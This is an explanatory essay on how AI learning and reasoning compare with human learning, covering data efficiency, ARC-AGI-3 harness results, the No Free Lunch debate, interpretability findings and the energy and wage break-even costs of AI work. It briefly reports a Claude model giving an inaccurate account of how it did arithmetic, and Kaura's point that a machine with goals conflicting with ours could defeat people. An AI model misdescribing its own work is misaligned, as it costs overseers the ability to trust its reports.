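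*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first-round winner of the 100-million-word track got about 85 per cent of the grammar items right. Llama 2, which Meta trained on some 2 trillion tokens, got about 84 per cent, and people agree with the answer key about 89 per cent of the time. On a broader set of language-understanding tasks, Llama 2 scored about 84 and the winner about 78. Many entrants tried presenting simple text before harder text, as parents might, but this mostly didn't help.

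The winning models had an advantage over children because they went through the same text hundreds of times. The organizers allowed at most ten passes in the 2025 round, but some entries still beat the best of earlier years, mainly through new network designs and training objectives. In that round, the organizers also let small models learn from a larger model's feedback. This produced good results, but the larger model had learned from far more text than any child hears.

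So models seem able to learn grammar from far less text than developers normally use. But the 2024 winner showed little knowledge of how the world works, scoring about 58 per cent on a test of basic facts about objects, space and people, where guessing gives 50. No entrant trained on 100 million words has come near an adult's general reasoning.

Part of the gap may exist because developers had little reason to close it. For years they had more text than they had the computing power to process, so they designed methods that saved computing rather than text. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how well a model could learn from a small, fixed amount of text with unlimited computing. Their best method, which combined stronger safeguards against memorizing with several models working together, needed about a fifth as much data as the standard method. This is a meaningful improvement,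 but it is small compared with a factor of 100,000.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

BabyLM measures how much experience a learner needs when it starts from nothing, whereas ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how quickly a learner with prior knowledge can work out something new. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can take a few actions, but gets no instructions or stated goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, the designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols so that players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and the behaviour of agents. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level without having seen the game before.

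The score depends on how many actions the model takes. For each level it finishes,

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the model's number of actions and h is roughly the median for the people who finished that level. A model that needs 10 actions where people need 10 gets 100 per cent. With 20 actions it gets 25 per cent, and with 100 it would get 1 per cent. Squaring the ratio makes it hard to score well by trying everything. A model that beats the human number can earn slightly more than 100 per cent on a level, to make up for a weaker one elsewhere.

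Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last has five times the weight of the first, and unfinished levels score zero. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as humans. A model that finished only the first level of every game, as slowly as this rule allows, would score about 0.3 per cent overall. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the launch in March 2026, scored 0.50 per cent.

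Scores then rose very fast. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in early July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one test set-up and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### What does the difference between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent mean?

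The two set-ups use different harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to the game and controls which parts of its earlier work the model can still access. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's maker designed for that model. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off.

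Since the model is the same, the difference mostly shows the effect of repeatedly losing earlier reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter, far better than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. On the games it solved in both, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens in the adapter, presumably because it didn't have to work things out again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

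The adapter seems the fairer of the two for a comparison with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago without having to write it down. The objection is that a harness can contain its designers' intelligence. In one experiment in the foundation's paper, a hand-built harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game and left it at 0 on another. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, rules out harnesses of that kind. But he accepts general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the adapter's features fit that description.

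The Standard harness remains the better way to compare models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent.

Newer models have gone further. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 per cent, both in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on that year's competition, gives the Standard score for each of them and both scores for Gemini 4 Argon. The scores for GPT-6 Astra are the ones that ARC Prize published in September:

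| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize doesn't say which harness produced Fable's score of 97.7 per cent. It was presumably the adapter, because the model's Standard score is much lower.

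### Have the models caught up at learning?

Astra finished the games, and in the adapter it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency even after machines could solve the games, and acknowledges that they haven't.

This result has limitations. The test counts only actions, so a model can reason at great length before each move without penalty. Running Astra in the adapter cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

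A bigger worry is that developers could have trained later models on thousands of similar games, since the format became public in March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move when a game used common mechanics, but it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same type, though the results can't show whether Anthropic did that. Human testers have often played video games too, but not thousands that closely resemble the test.

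### The case that people generalize better

The argument that machines learn too slowly is older than language models. In 2017 the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues discussed a DeepMind network that had learned to play Atari games from the screen images. It had practised each game for about 924 hours, while the professional player it was compared with had practised for about two. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo, the network scored less than a tenth as much as the human. Lake and colleagues thought people did better because they already understood objects, goals and causes.

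That particular gap has since narrowed. In 2021 a system called EfficientZero learned 26 Atari games from two hours of play each and beat the human score on the median game. It did this partly by building a model of each game and practising inside it.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025 that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, but is likely to have a worse career than a student who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. This resemblance, he thinks, would explain why models do brilliantly on tests but make odd mistakes in ordinary work. He also noted that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Unlike van Rooij and colleagues, who tried to prove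 that learning human-like behaviour from samples is intractable, he thinks researchers can solve this problem.

The ARC-AGI-3 results came after these remarks and count against the strongest version of them, since the models learned new games in fewer actions than people needed. But if much of the improvement came from practice on similar games, Astra would be a very good example of the 10,000-hour student. A fair test would need tasks that neither the developers nor the models could have prepared for, and such tasks stop being new soon after publication.

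### How much did evolution learn in advance?

A common reply is that the comparison leaves out evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped a baby's brain, while a language model starts from random numbers. On this view, pre-training on trillions of words corresponds to evolution and childhood together.

Evolution has to pass on what it learned through the genome, which is small. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each of four possible kinds, so it holds

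3.1 × 10^9 letters × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10^9 bits

or about 775 megabytes. By one estimate, natural selection preserves only about 8 per cent of it, or some 60 megabytes, and that has to describe the liver and the skin as well as the brain. A brain has at least 10^14 synapses. Recording just one bit about each would take 16,000 times the capacity of the whole genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. Genes can supply rules for wiring a brain, but they can't list the connections, and they certainly can't hold a substitute for trillions of words.

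A few built-in rules can still greatly reduce the experience a learner needs. Suppose a network has to recognize a cat that could be in any of 100 places in a picture. Without built-in assumptions, it may need examples of cats in all 100. If its designer builds in the rule that a cat looks the same wherever it is, the network needs examples in only one place. The rule takes a few lines of code and cuts the data needed by a factor of up to 100. Evolution may have given babies many rules like this, such as an expectation that hidden objects still exist, along with a tendency to pay attention to faces and voices.

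Sutskever doubts that such inherited knowledge is enough to explain how quickly people learn. It could explain why they are so good at seeing and moving, which mattered to their ancestors for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He takes this as a sign that people have a better way of learning than AI systems do.

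A comparison with chimpanzees supports the same conclusion. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ in about 35 million single letters, and a compact list of these would take up about 40 megabytes, not counting inserted and deleted stretches. Most of the differences seem to have no effect. Whatever lets people learn algebra when chimpanzees can't must therefore fit into a small amount of information, perhaps combined with a brain three times as large.

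Evolution can therefore explain part of the human advantage, as the source of a good learning method and some useful starting assumptions. But this makes the advantage look less permanent, because engineers might also find a method that fits into a few megabytes, or a different one that works as well. The genome's size doesn't show how hard that search would be, though, and evolution had a very long time for it.

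### What children get besides words

Children also see, hear and touch things, and none of that appears in a count of words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has used a calculation like the following. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^6 bytes ≈ 10^14 bytes

At about four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens come to 6 × 10^13 bytes. By this count, small children get slightly more data than language models.

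Raw bytes are a poor measure of experience, though, because one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, while each sentence of text tends to add something. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason well without visual data. Rich senses surely help, but they can't explain how people learn to reason from 11 trillion fewer words than AI systems.

How children use their senses may matter more than how much information their senses take in. A child can get information she lacks by dropping a spoon to see what happens or asking about something that puzzles her. A language model has no control over the order of the text in its main training. Still, a network can learn some things from a child's view of the world without this control. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one small child wore at intervals.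 Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing.

### Learning from a prompt

A trained model can also learn from examples in its prompt, the text that a user gives it, without changing its parameters. In 2024, Google researchers tested this with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. It then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

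This is fast learning, and it is the kind that ARC-AGI-3 measures. It suggests that training on an enormous amount of text gives a model a general ability to learn, as well as a store of facts. If so, comparing that text with a child's 100 million words is a way to compare how the model and the child got that ability, while the comparison with an adult's first hour on a new subject is about how well each learner can use it.

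However, a model loses what it learns from a prompt once the prompt is gone, unless other software saves it. A new employee keeps improving with experience for months, but a model has to rely on notes or stored conversations to do so. The gap between the two harnesses shows how much a model can lose when that memory is poor, even within a single game.

### One education for every copy

Even if training a model always takes 100,000 times as many words as raising a person, developers have to do it only once. They can then copy the parameters to as many machines as they like. If one training run uses D words and the model runs as N copies, the share of each copy is

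words per copy = D / N

With D at 11 trillion words, a model that runs as 110,000 copies has used 100 million words per copy, the same as a person. If it runs as a million copies, it has used 11 million words per copy, which is roughly what a child hears by age three. Dividing the training words among copies in this way depends on digital hardware, because Hinton's mortal computers would each have to learn separately.

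Nobody can copy a human education in this way. Through teaching and books, a student can master in a term what took Newton years, but every student still has to spend the term. A million accountants must each be trained, and so must the people who replace them when they retire.

Sharing makes slow learning less of a problem, but it doesn't provide more data. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if the trend continued. Little has been written about many subjects. If a factory has 200 pages of notes about a machine that nobody else owns, a new engineer and an AI system both have to learn from those 200 pages, and running a million copies of the system would not add to them.

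## Must a machine reason like a human to do what human reasoning does?

Some AI systems now match people at some professional tasks, or learn unfamiliar games as fast as people do, without reproducing a brain's process. If machines can do what human reasoning does by other means, the computing resources needed to copy a brain matter only for projects that aim to copy one.

Kaura's main argument in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, the 2017 reply to Kelly, was that a machine need not reason like a human to do what human reasoning does. Kaura judges a machine by how well it predicts and influences the actual world compared with humanity as a whole. Planning deliveries across a city, for example, means predicting traffic, comparing routes and choosing one. None of these steps requires simulating neurons or, in Kaura's view, vast resources.

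Some problems have proven limits that apply to both brains and computers. Sorting N items by comparing them takes at least about N log₂ N comparisons, and there is a limit to how much anyone can learn from a fixed set of noisy data. Sorting a million names takes roughly 20 million comparisons. A person making one comparison a second would need about eight months without sleep, while a laptop needs about a second.

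Kaura's argument was mostly about who had the burden of proof, since there was little evidence either way in 2017. Energy measurements made since then support the argument for some kinds of work, but not all.

### What Kelly and Kaura still disagree about

Kelly welcomes machines that think differently from people. In the Technium version of his essay, he expects some hard problems in science and business to need new kinds of thinking that work alongside ours.

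Kelly disputes that any of this makes machines "smarter". He thinks intelligence is a bundle of many separate skills, so squirrels, people and machines can't be ranked on a single ladder. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do. He also compares minds to physical machines. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

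Kaura doesn't find this reassuring, because a machine with goals that conflict with ours could defeat us whether or not we call it smarter. It also wouldn't have to be better than us at everything, such as telling jokes, if it were good enough at strategy, engineering and persuasion.

The remaining disagreement is about whether one system can be far better than people at enough of the important skills at once. The resources needed to emulate a brain have no bearing on that. Kelly doubts that one system can do this because of the engineer's maxim that nobody can optimize everything. By that reasoning, a general-purpose mind will do many things fairly well and none of them very well. He also asks why humans couldn't already be at or near the limit of intelligence.

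Kaura replies that Kelly gives no positive evidence for this, and that many limits on human intelligence come from biology. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head. Smaller neurons would allow a denser and faster brain, but neurons are already near the size at which randomly opening ion channels would set off false spikes. Computers have limits of their own, but there is no reason for those to fall at the human level of ability.

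### The trade-off argument and the No Free Lunch theorem

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed the trade-off argument in a 2017 essay that he has since updated. He asks us to imagine an organism that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Evolution can't produce such an organism, because a change that helps in one environment usually hurts in another. Hoel thinks superintelligence is impossible for the same reason. He says no single brain or network will play perfect Go, move with agility, bluff at poker, factor enormous numbers and plan world domination.

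Hoel supports this with a mathematical result. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied methods that search for the best solution to a problem by trying one candidate after another. They proved that for any two search methods, a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over every possible problem f. A problem here is a rule that gives each candidate a score. The number of different candidates tried is m, and d is the list of scores that the method finds. The equation means that all methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. If one method beats another on some problems, it must lose by the same total amount on the rest. Even random search does as well as any other method by this standard.

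Suppose, for example, that each of three boxes either holds a coin or is empty, so there are eight ways to fill them. If a searcher may open only one box, she finds a coin in four of the eight cases whichever box she chooses, so no choice is better than another. If she may open two, she finds at least one coin in six of the eight cases, whether or not she uses the contents of the first box to choose the second.

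If whoever fills the boxes always puts coins in at least two neighbouring ones, only three fillings are possible: left and middle, middle and right, or all three. The middle box holds a coin in all three fillings, and the left box in two. Across all eight fillings the two boxes would hold a coin equally often, because the left box holds one in two of the other five and the middle box in only one. But those five never occur, so the searcher loses nothing by opening the middle box.

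The actual world is more like the second case. As AISafety.info points out in an introductory article, "no free lunch" holds only over all theoretically possible sequences. Most of these have no pattern. Fewer than one in 500 strings of zeros and ones has a description at least ten digits shorter than the string. An average over all possible problems is therefore mostly an average over random noise, which nobody can or needs to predict.

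Wolpert and Macready accept that the problems people face in practice aren't spread evenly over all possible ones. But they warn that this structure justifies a method only if the method fits it, as opening the middle box does. For Hoel's argument, the important question is whether one method can fit a wide range of real problems or whether each needs its own.

There is some reason to think that one learning method can work well on many kinds of problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, shows that some methods do better than others on average if simpler problems are more likely than complicated ones. Their ideal method would need unlimited computing, so no machine could run it. But *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real learning problems share a lot of structure and that ordinary neural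 networks are already well suited to it.

People are also evidence against the strong reading of the theorem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) observes that human brains still worked on the Moon, although natural selection never prepared them for it. The Moon is enough like the Earth that learning from past experience still works there.

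The theorem has even less to do with the resources that reasoning uses. Wolpert and Macready count only how many different candidates a method tries, and they exclude running time from their results. Two machines that tried the same candidates in the same order would be equal under the theorem, even if one took a second and the other took a century.

### What survives of the trade-off argument

Hoel knows that the theorem covers all possible problems without weighting them by how likely they are. He therefore relies on a looser "No Free Lunch principle", which he thinks applies across evolution, learning and engineering. In 2017 he could point to networks that did badly at every task except the one they had learned. In a later note he concedes that single systems now do well at many tasks, and he expects AI as general as a human within his lifetime, but he still thinks true superintelligence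 is impossible.

The looser principle is reasonable, but it doesn't show how close people are to the limit. A trade-off forces a choice only when a mind is already making the best possible use of its resources. Suppose a machine has 100 points to divide between two skills, and people have 20 in one and 30 in the other. A machine with 50 in each could improve at one only by getting worse at the other, but it would still beat people at both. A bigger machine might have 1,000 points to divide. One of Hoel's readers similarly argued that no free lunch theorem stops humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems.

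Kaura adds that human abilities don't seem to trade off against each other. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, whereas we would expect the opposite if better memory always meant worse reasoning.

The trade-off argument is partly right. With the same resources, a specialist can usually beat a generalist at the specialist's own job. A free chess program on a phone plays better than any person, and it would be wasteful to use a language model with a trillion parameters instead. This is a good reason to expect many kinds of AI system rather than one. But a general system can run specialized programs when a task calls for them, just as an accountant uses a calculator. Kelly's claim that no single entity will do everything better than people may then depend on whether we count the general system and its tools as one entity.

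### How much do today's systems imitate people?

Language models imitate people in one way, because their main training teaches them to predict text that people wrote. The text contains people's conclusions and sometimes their steps, but not the brain activity that produced them. Developers then train reasoning models by trial and error on problems with answers that a computer can check. This training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer, whether or not a person would have reasoned that way.

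Early language models even made some of the same mistakes as people. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, a 2023 paper, found that models began to make intuitive errors of this kind as they grew larger, and that the errors disappeared in ChatGPT. So models may resemble people at one stage of development but not at the next.

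Researchers have to look inside models to find out whether they use human methods. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other works out the last digit exactly, using the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it.

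A person adding in her head might also think "a bit under 100, ending in 5", and people are sometimes wrong about how they reached an answer too. Anthropic's tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

A stranger example comes from Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a study by a company that investigates how AI models work. Asked what month comes six months after August, a small Llama model turns August into the number 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It represents each number as positions on several circles, rather as a clock face represents both 3:00 and 15:00 by the same position. Each circle records the remainder after division by some number. For 8 + 6, the model works out in parallel that

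- on the circle for 2, 0 + 0 = 0
- on the circle for 5, 3 + 1 = 4
- on the circle for 10, 8 + 6 = 14, which leaves 4

A larger circle, for 100, gives the approximate size of the sum, which distinguishes 14 from 4 or 24. Changing the positions on the circles changed the model's answer to a different month, but only when the researchers made the signals many times stronger than normal. They also call their account incomplete. Still, it is hard to imagine a person working out a date this way.

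### Do people and models find the same problems hard?

The best evidence that models reason somewhat as people do comes from measurements of effort. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, a 2025 paper by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, compared how long people took to solve problems with how many tokens reasoning models wrote before answering the same problems. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the study covered seven types of problem, and problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. The same pattern held across types, with arithmetic needing the least effort from both and puzzles about patterns in coloured grids needing the most.

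Fedorenko finds the match striking because nobody designed it. Developers want correct answers and don't care whether a model reaches them the way a person would. She and de Varda don't claim that the models recreate human intelligence, and they don't know whether models represent information the way brains do.

A match in effort can also arise without a shared process. For example, multiplying six-digit numbers takes more steps than multiplying two-digit ones by almost any method. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to avoid this problem by using questions with no formal sign of how hard they are. People and models read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two explanations fitted better. Arthur compared how long 120 people took on 160 questions with how many tokens seven reasoning models used. After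 allowing for the length of the question, the correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match. The highest explains only about 30 per cent of the variation in people's times.

DeepSeek-V3, a model without special training in reasoning, had a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. Arthur could not rule out that the difference was due to chance, so it isn't clear that training in reasoning is what makes models resemble people here.

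People and models also tended to miss the same questions. People were right 85 per cent of the time when at least three-quarters of the models were right, but only 49 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, when at least three-quarters were wrong. Arthur takes this as a sign that the models were reasoning rather than remembering answers. But some of the questions that both missed may just have been ambiguous, which would confuse any reasoner.

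Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found evidence of a difference by reanalysing de Varda and colleagues' data and the human experiments behind it. Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On 400 grid puzzles, people who solved a given puzzle had spent about 27 per cent longer on it than people who failed. The models' failed attempts, by contrast, were about twice as long as their successful ones, and the difference from people remained after Wang allowed for the difficulty of each puzzle. The models' failures also contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm".

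This may be because some people give up early on a puzzle they don't expect to solve, while models keep producing text. The pattern was similar for problems that test intuition, but results were mixed for a third task, on logical relations, where each model made only five to eight errors. Wang also had only one attempt by each model at each problem, so he could compare different models but not repeated attempts by the same one.

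Wang describes other doubts about the original study. One group of critics found that making models reason longer hardly changed their accuracy on five of six tasks. Another critic argued that the written reasoning may be a kind of performance rather than a record of effort. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that a model's match with human times stays the same when users change its reasoning-effort setting, which suggests that the match comes from training rather than from how much the model writes on a particular occasion.

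These studies suggest that the same problems are, to some extent, hard for both people and models, but that the two often respond to difficulty differently. The similarity isn't evidence that capable machines must copy the brain. Even a model that took exactly the same steps as a person would not have to simulate neurons, so it would avoid most of the computing that brain emulation requires.

### What machines have done without human methods

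AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind described in 2017, is the classic case of a machine that surpassed people without learning from them. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had learned from games between strong human players before it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and played against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

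DeepMind also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human experts. It predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but was worse at winning, so human-style play was not the best target, at least for Go.

AlphaGo Zero used experience very inefficiently. It played far more games than a person could in a lifetime, since even ten games a day for 50 years comes to only about 180,000. Go also suits this kind of learning unusually well, because the rules never change and a computer can tell who has won, while most human reasoning can't be checked automatically.

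Programs can check the answers to some mathematical questions, and AI has progressed very fast in mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems from the research group Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. The hardest set, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that could take a specialist weeks. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared that the set could no longer distinguish between the best models.

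The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected many faulty problems in June 2026 and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI also commissioned much of FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, although Epoch withholds some. But the corrections and OpenAI's access can't explain most of the rise from 5 to nearly 98 per cent.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, Astra didn't surpass people from scratch, because it learned from an enormous amount of mathematics that they wrote. This doesn't affect the argument about efficiency, because a machine can learn from human knowledge, as every student does, without simulating the people who produced it.

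### Will efficiency push AI towards the brain's design?

Jacob Cannell accepts that AI need not begin as a copy of the brain, but he thinks competition will make it more brain-like. *Brain Efficiency* argues that if brains are close to the physical limits of efficiency, designs unlike the brain will lose because they need too much energy. Cannell says this view explains the success of neural networks, which were inspired by neurons. It also implies that advanced AI will use roughly as much computing and data as a brain does, and that it will need something like an upbringing.

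The success of neural networks fits his view, but the prediction about data has done badly so far. Language models train on about 100,000 times as many words as a person encounters, and they have nothing much like a childhood. Batching many users' requests also counts against him, because it saves energy in a way no brain can.

His argument also depends on the disputed claim that brains are near the limit. Even if they are, there may be more than one efficient design. An AI system also only has to be worth its price, which is much easier than being as efficient as possible. A company that earns $50 from an hour of a machine's work would keep using it even if a more brain-like machine would save a dollar of electricity.

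Cannell may still be right about hardware, since engineers have good reason to put memory beside computation, as the brain does. But a chip built this way can run a language model or a chess program, so brain-like hardware doesn't imply human-style reasoning.

### Seeing and moving

The case for the brain's methods is strongest for the abilities that evolution has had longest to refine. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people aren't very good at it. It seems hard only because we have to do it consciously.

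In an essay on Edge, Moravec adds that conscious reasoning handles only a few bits of information, while the processing beneath it involves billions of noisy neural signals. He thought programs that reason by explicit rules would do very well at tasks people can explain, but would continue to lack verbal common sense and an understanding of what the senses take in. He expected efficient programs for perception to contribute most to human-level AI.

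He was largely right about programs with hand-written rules, but engineers have since stopped trying to write the rules down. Networks that learn from examples now recognize objects and answer common-sense questions, and the methods behind them came partly from research on perception.

Movement has taken longer, but robots improved a lot in 2026. In April, a humanoid robot made by the phone company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record of about 57 minutes. The previous year's winning robot took 2 hours and 40 minutes. Also in April, Sony's researchers reported in *Nature* that their table-tennis robot, Ace, had won three of its five matches against elite players, though it lost to professionals. Ace learned to play by trial and error in simulation rather than by copying people's strokes, but some of the cameras it uses to follow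 the ball are modeled on the retina.

Running along a road and returning a ball are narrow skills, and a robot designed for one would be no use at the other. Ordinary housework is a better test of Moravec's point because every kitchen is different and objects slip, bend and spill. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, robots had to do 50 household chores in simulated homes. The winning system scored 26 per cent, even with credit for partly finished chores. Most people could do almost all of those chores without much thought. The result is nearly a year old, though, and the field changes quickly.

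## If the brain stays cheaper, what would that stop AI systems from doing?

If silicon always needed more energy than a brain to do the same reasoning, machines would have a cost disadvantage. Measurements already contradict this assumption for some tasks, but even if it held, the extra energy would limit what a machine could do only when a task needed more power, money or time than anyone could supply. A car uses roughly 30 times as much energy per mile as a cyclist, and people still drive because they can afford the petrol and want to arrive sooner.

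The simplest limit is power. The most detailed neuron model in the H100 comparison needs 700 gigawatts, and nobody could run a machine that needed that much, however valuable its output was.

How much a company would spend on electricity depends on what the work is worth. A machine that needed 100 megawatts would use $10,000 of electricity an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. No company would pay that to answer its email, but it might to design a drug that could earn billions.

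Slow reasoning prevents an AI system from doing a task only when the task has a deadline. A robot that needs a minute to work out how to catch a falling glass will fail even if its electricity is free.

### The break-even with a human wage

For ordinary work, the obvious comparison is with a wage. If a machine works at the same speed as a person, then

break-even power = hourly wage / cost of running one kilowatt for an hour

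At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a $30 hourly wage would buy 300 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The machine could therefore draw 300 kilowatts, 15,000 times the brain's 20 watts, before its electricity cost more than the person's wage.

Hardware costs much more than electricity. Epoch AI modelled a one-gigawatt data centre filled with NVIDIA's GB200 servers and put the full cost of owning and running it at $8.5 million per megawatt per year. That is 97 cents per kilowatt-hour, almost ten times the price of the electricity. At that cost, the break-even falls to 31 kilowatts.

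| What the cost includes | Cost of one kilowatt for an hour | Break-even power | Compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity only | $0.10 | 300 kW | 15,000 times |
| Everything, running all year | $0.97 | 31 kW | 1,550 times |
| Everything, running 2,000 hours a year | $3.90 | 8 kW | about 400 times |

The last row is lower because the owner pays for the chips even when they are idle. Epoch AI calls its model stylized, and real costs vary with the servers, the location and the financing. Customers also pay for the developer's research and profit, and employers pay for more than wages.

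On these figures, a computer could replace a person at a job even if the brain were hundreds of times more energy-efficient. But a full copy of a brain would be expensive. The H100 chips needed to hold a brain's synapses would draw between 125 kilowatts and 1.25 megawatts, which would cost about $120 to $1,200 an hour at 97 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is as much as some lawyers charge and more than most office workers earn.

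### The cost of a finished task

An employer cares about the cost of a usable result, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking. In the software tasks that Zeinali and colleagues tested, each attempt by the AI agent used about a tenth of a kilowatt-hour, which comes to ten cents at Epoch AI's figure for the full cost of a data centre. The expert's 3.67 hours would cost $110 at $30 an hour.

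If the expert checks each result and redoes the failures, as in the earlier energy estimate, checking costs $15 per task and redoing adds an average of $22. The total is about $37, nearly all of it for human time. The agent could use about 760 times as much energy as it does now, or 1,000 times as much as the expert's brain, before the total reached $110. Checking and redoing therefore lower the break-even by about a third, but an agent far less energy-efficient than the brain could still be cheaper than the expert.

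The time people spend checking and correcting an AI system's work can also cancel the saving completely. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent more than 100 hours building a system of AI agents to sort his email and draft replies. He still had to open and read each draft, which took 10 to 30 seconds, and he often spent another minute editing it. When he timed himself, ordinary Gmail was faster, and more efficient chips would not have shortened his reading and editing.

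Machine costs vary widely too. Epoch AI estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That much data-centre use costs less than a tenth of a cent, while GPT-6 Astra's games on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $340 each.

### How many could run at once?

Jacob Cannell estimates that a brain-sized network would need about 1,000 GPUs to store its connections, but that the same GPUs could run about 1,000 copies of it at once. He puts their total power at about a megawatt, or one kilowatt per copy. The one-kilowatt figure holds only if the copies share the same connection strengths. If each copy learned separately, it would need its own memory to store its connections, and 100 kilowatts per copy would be more realistic.

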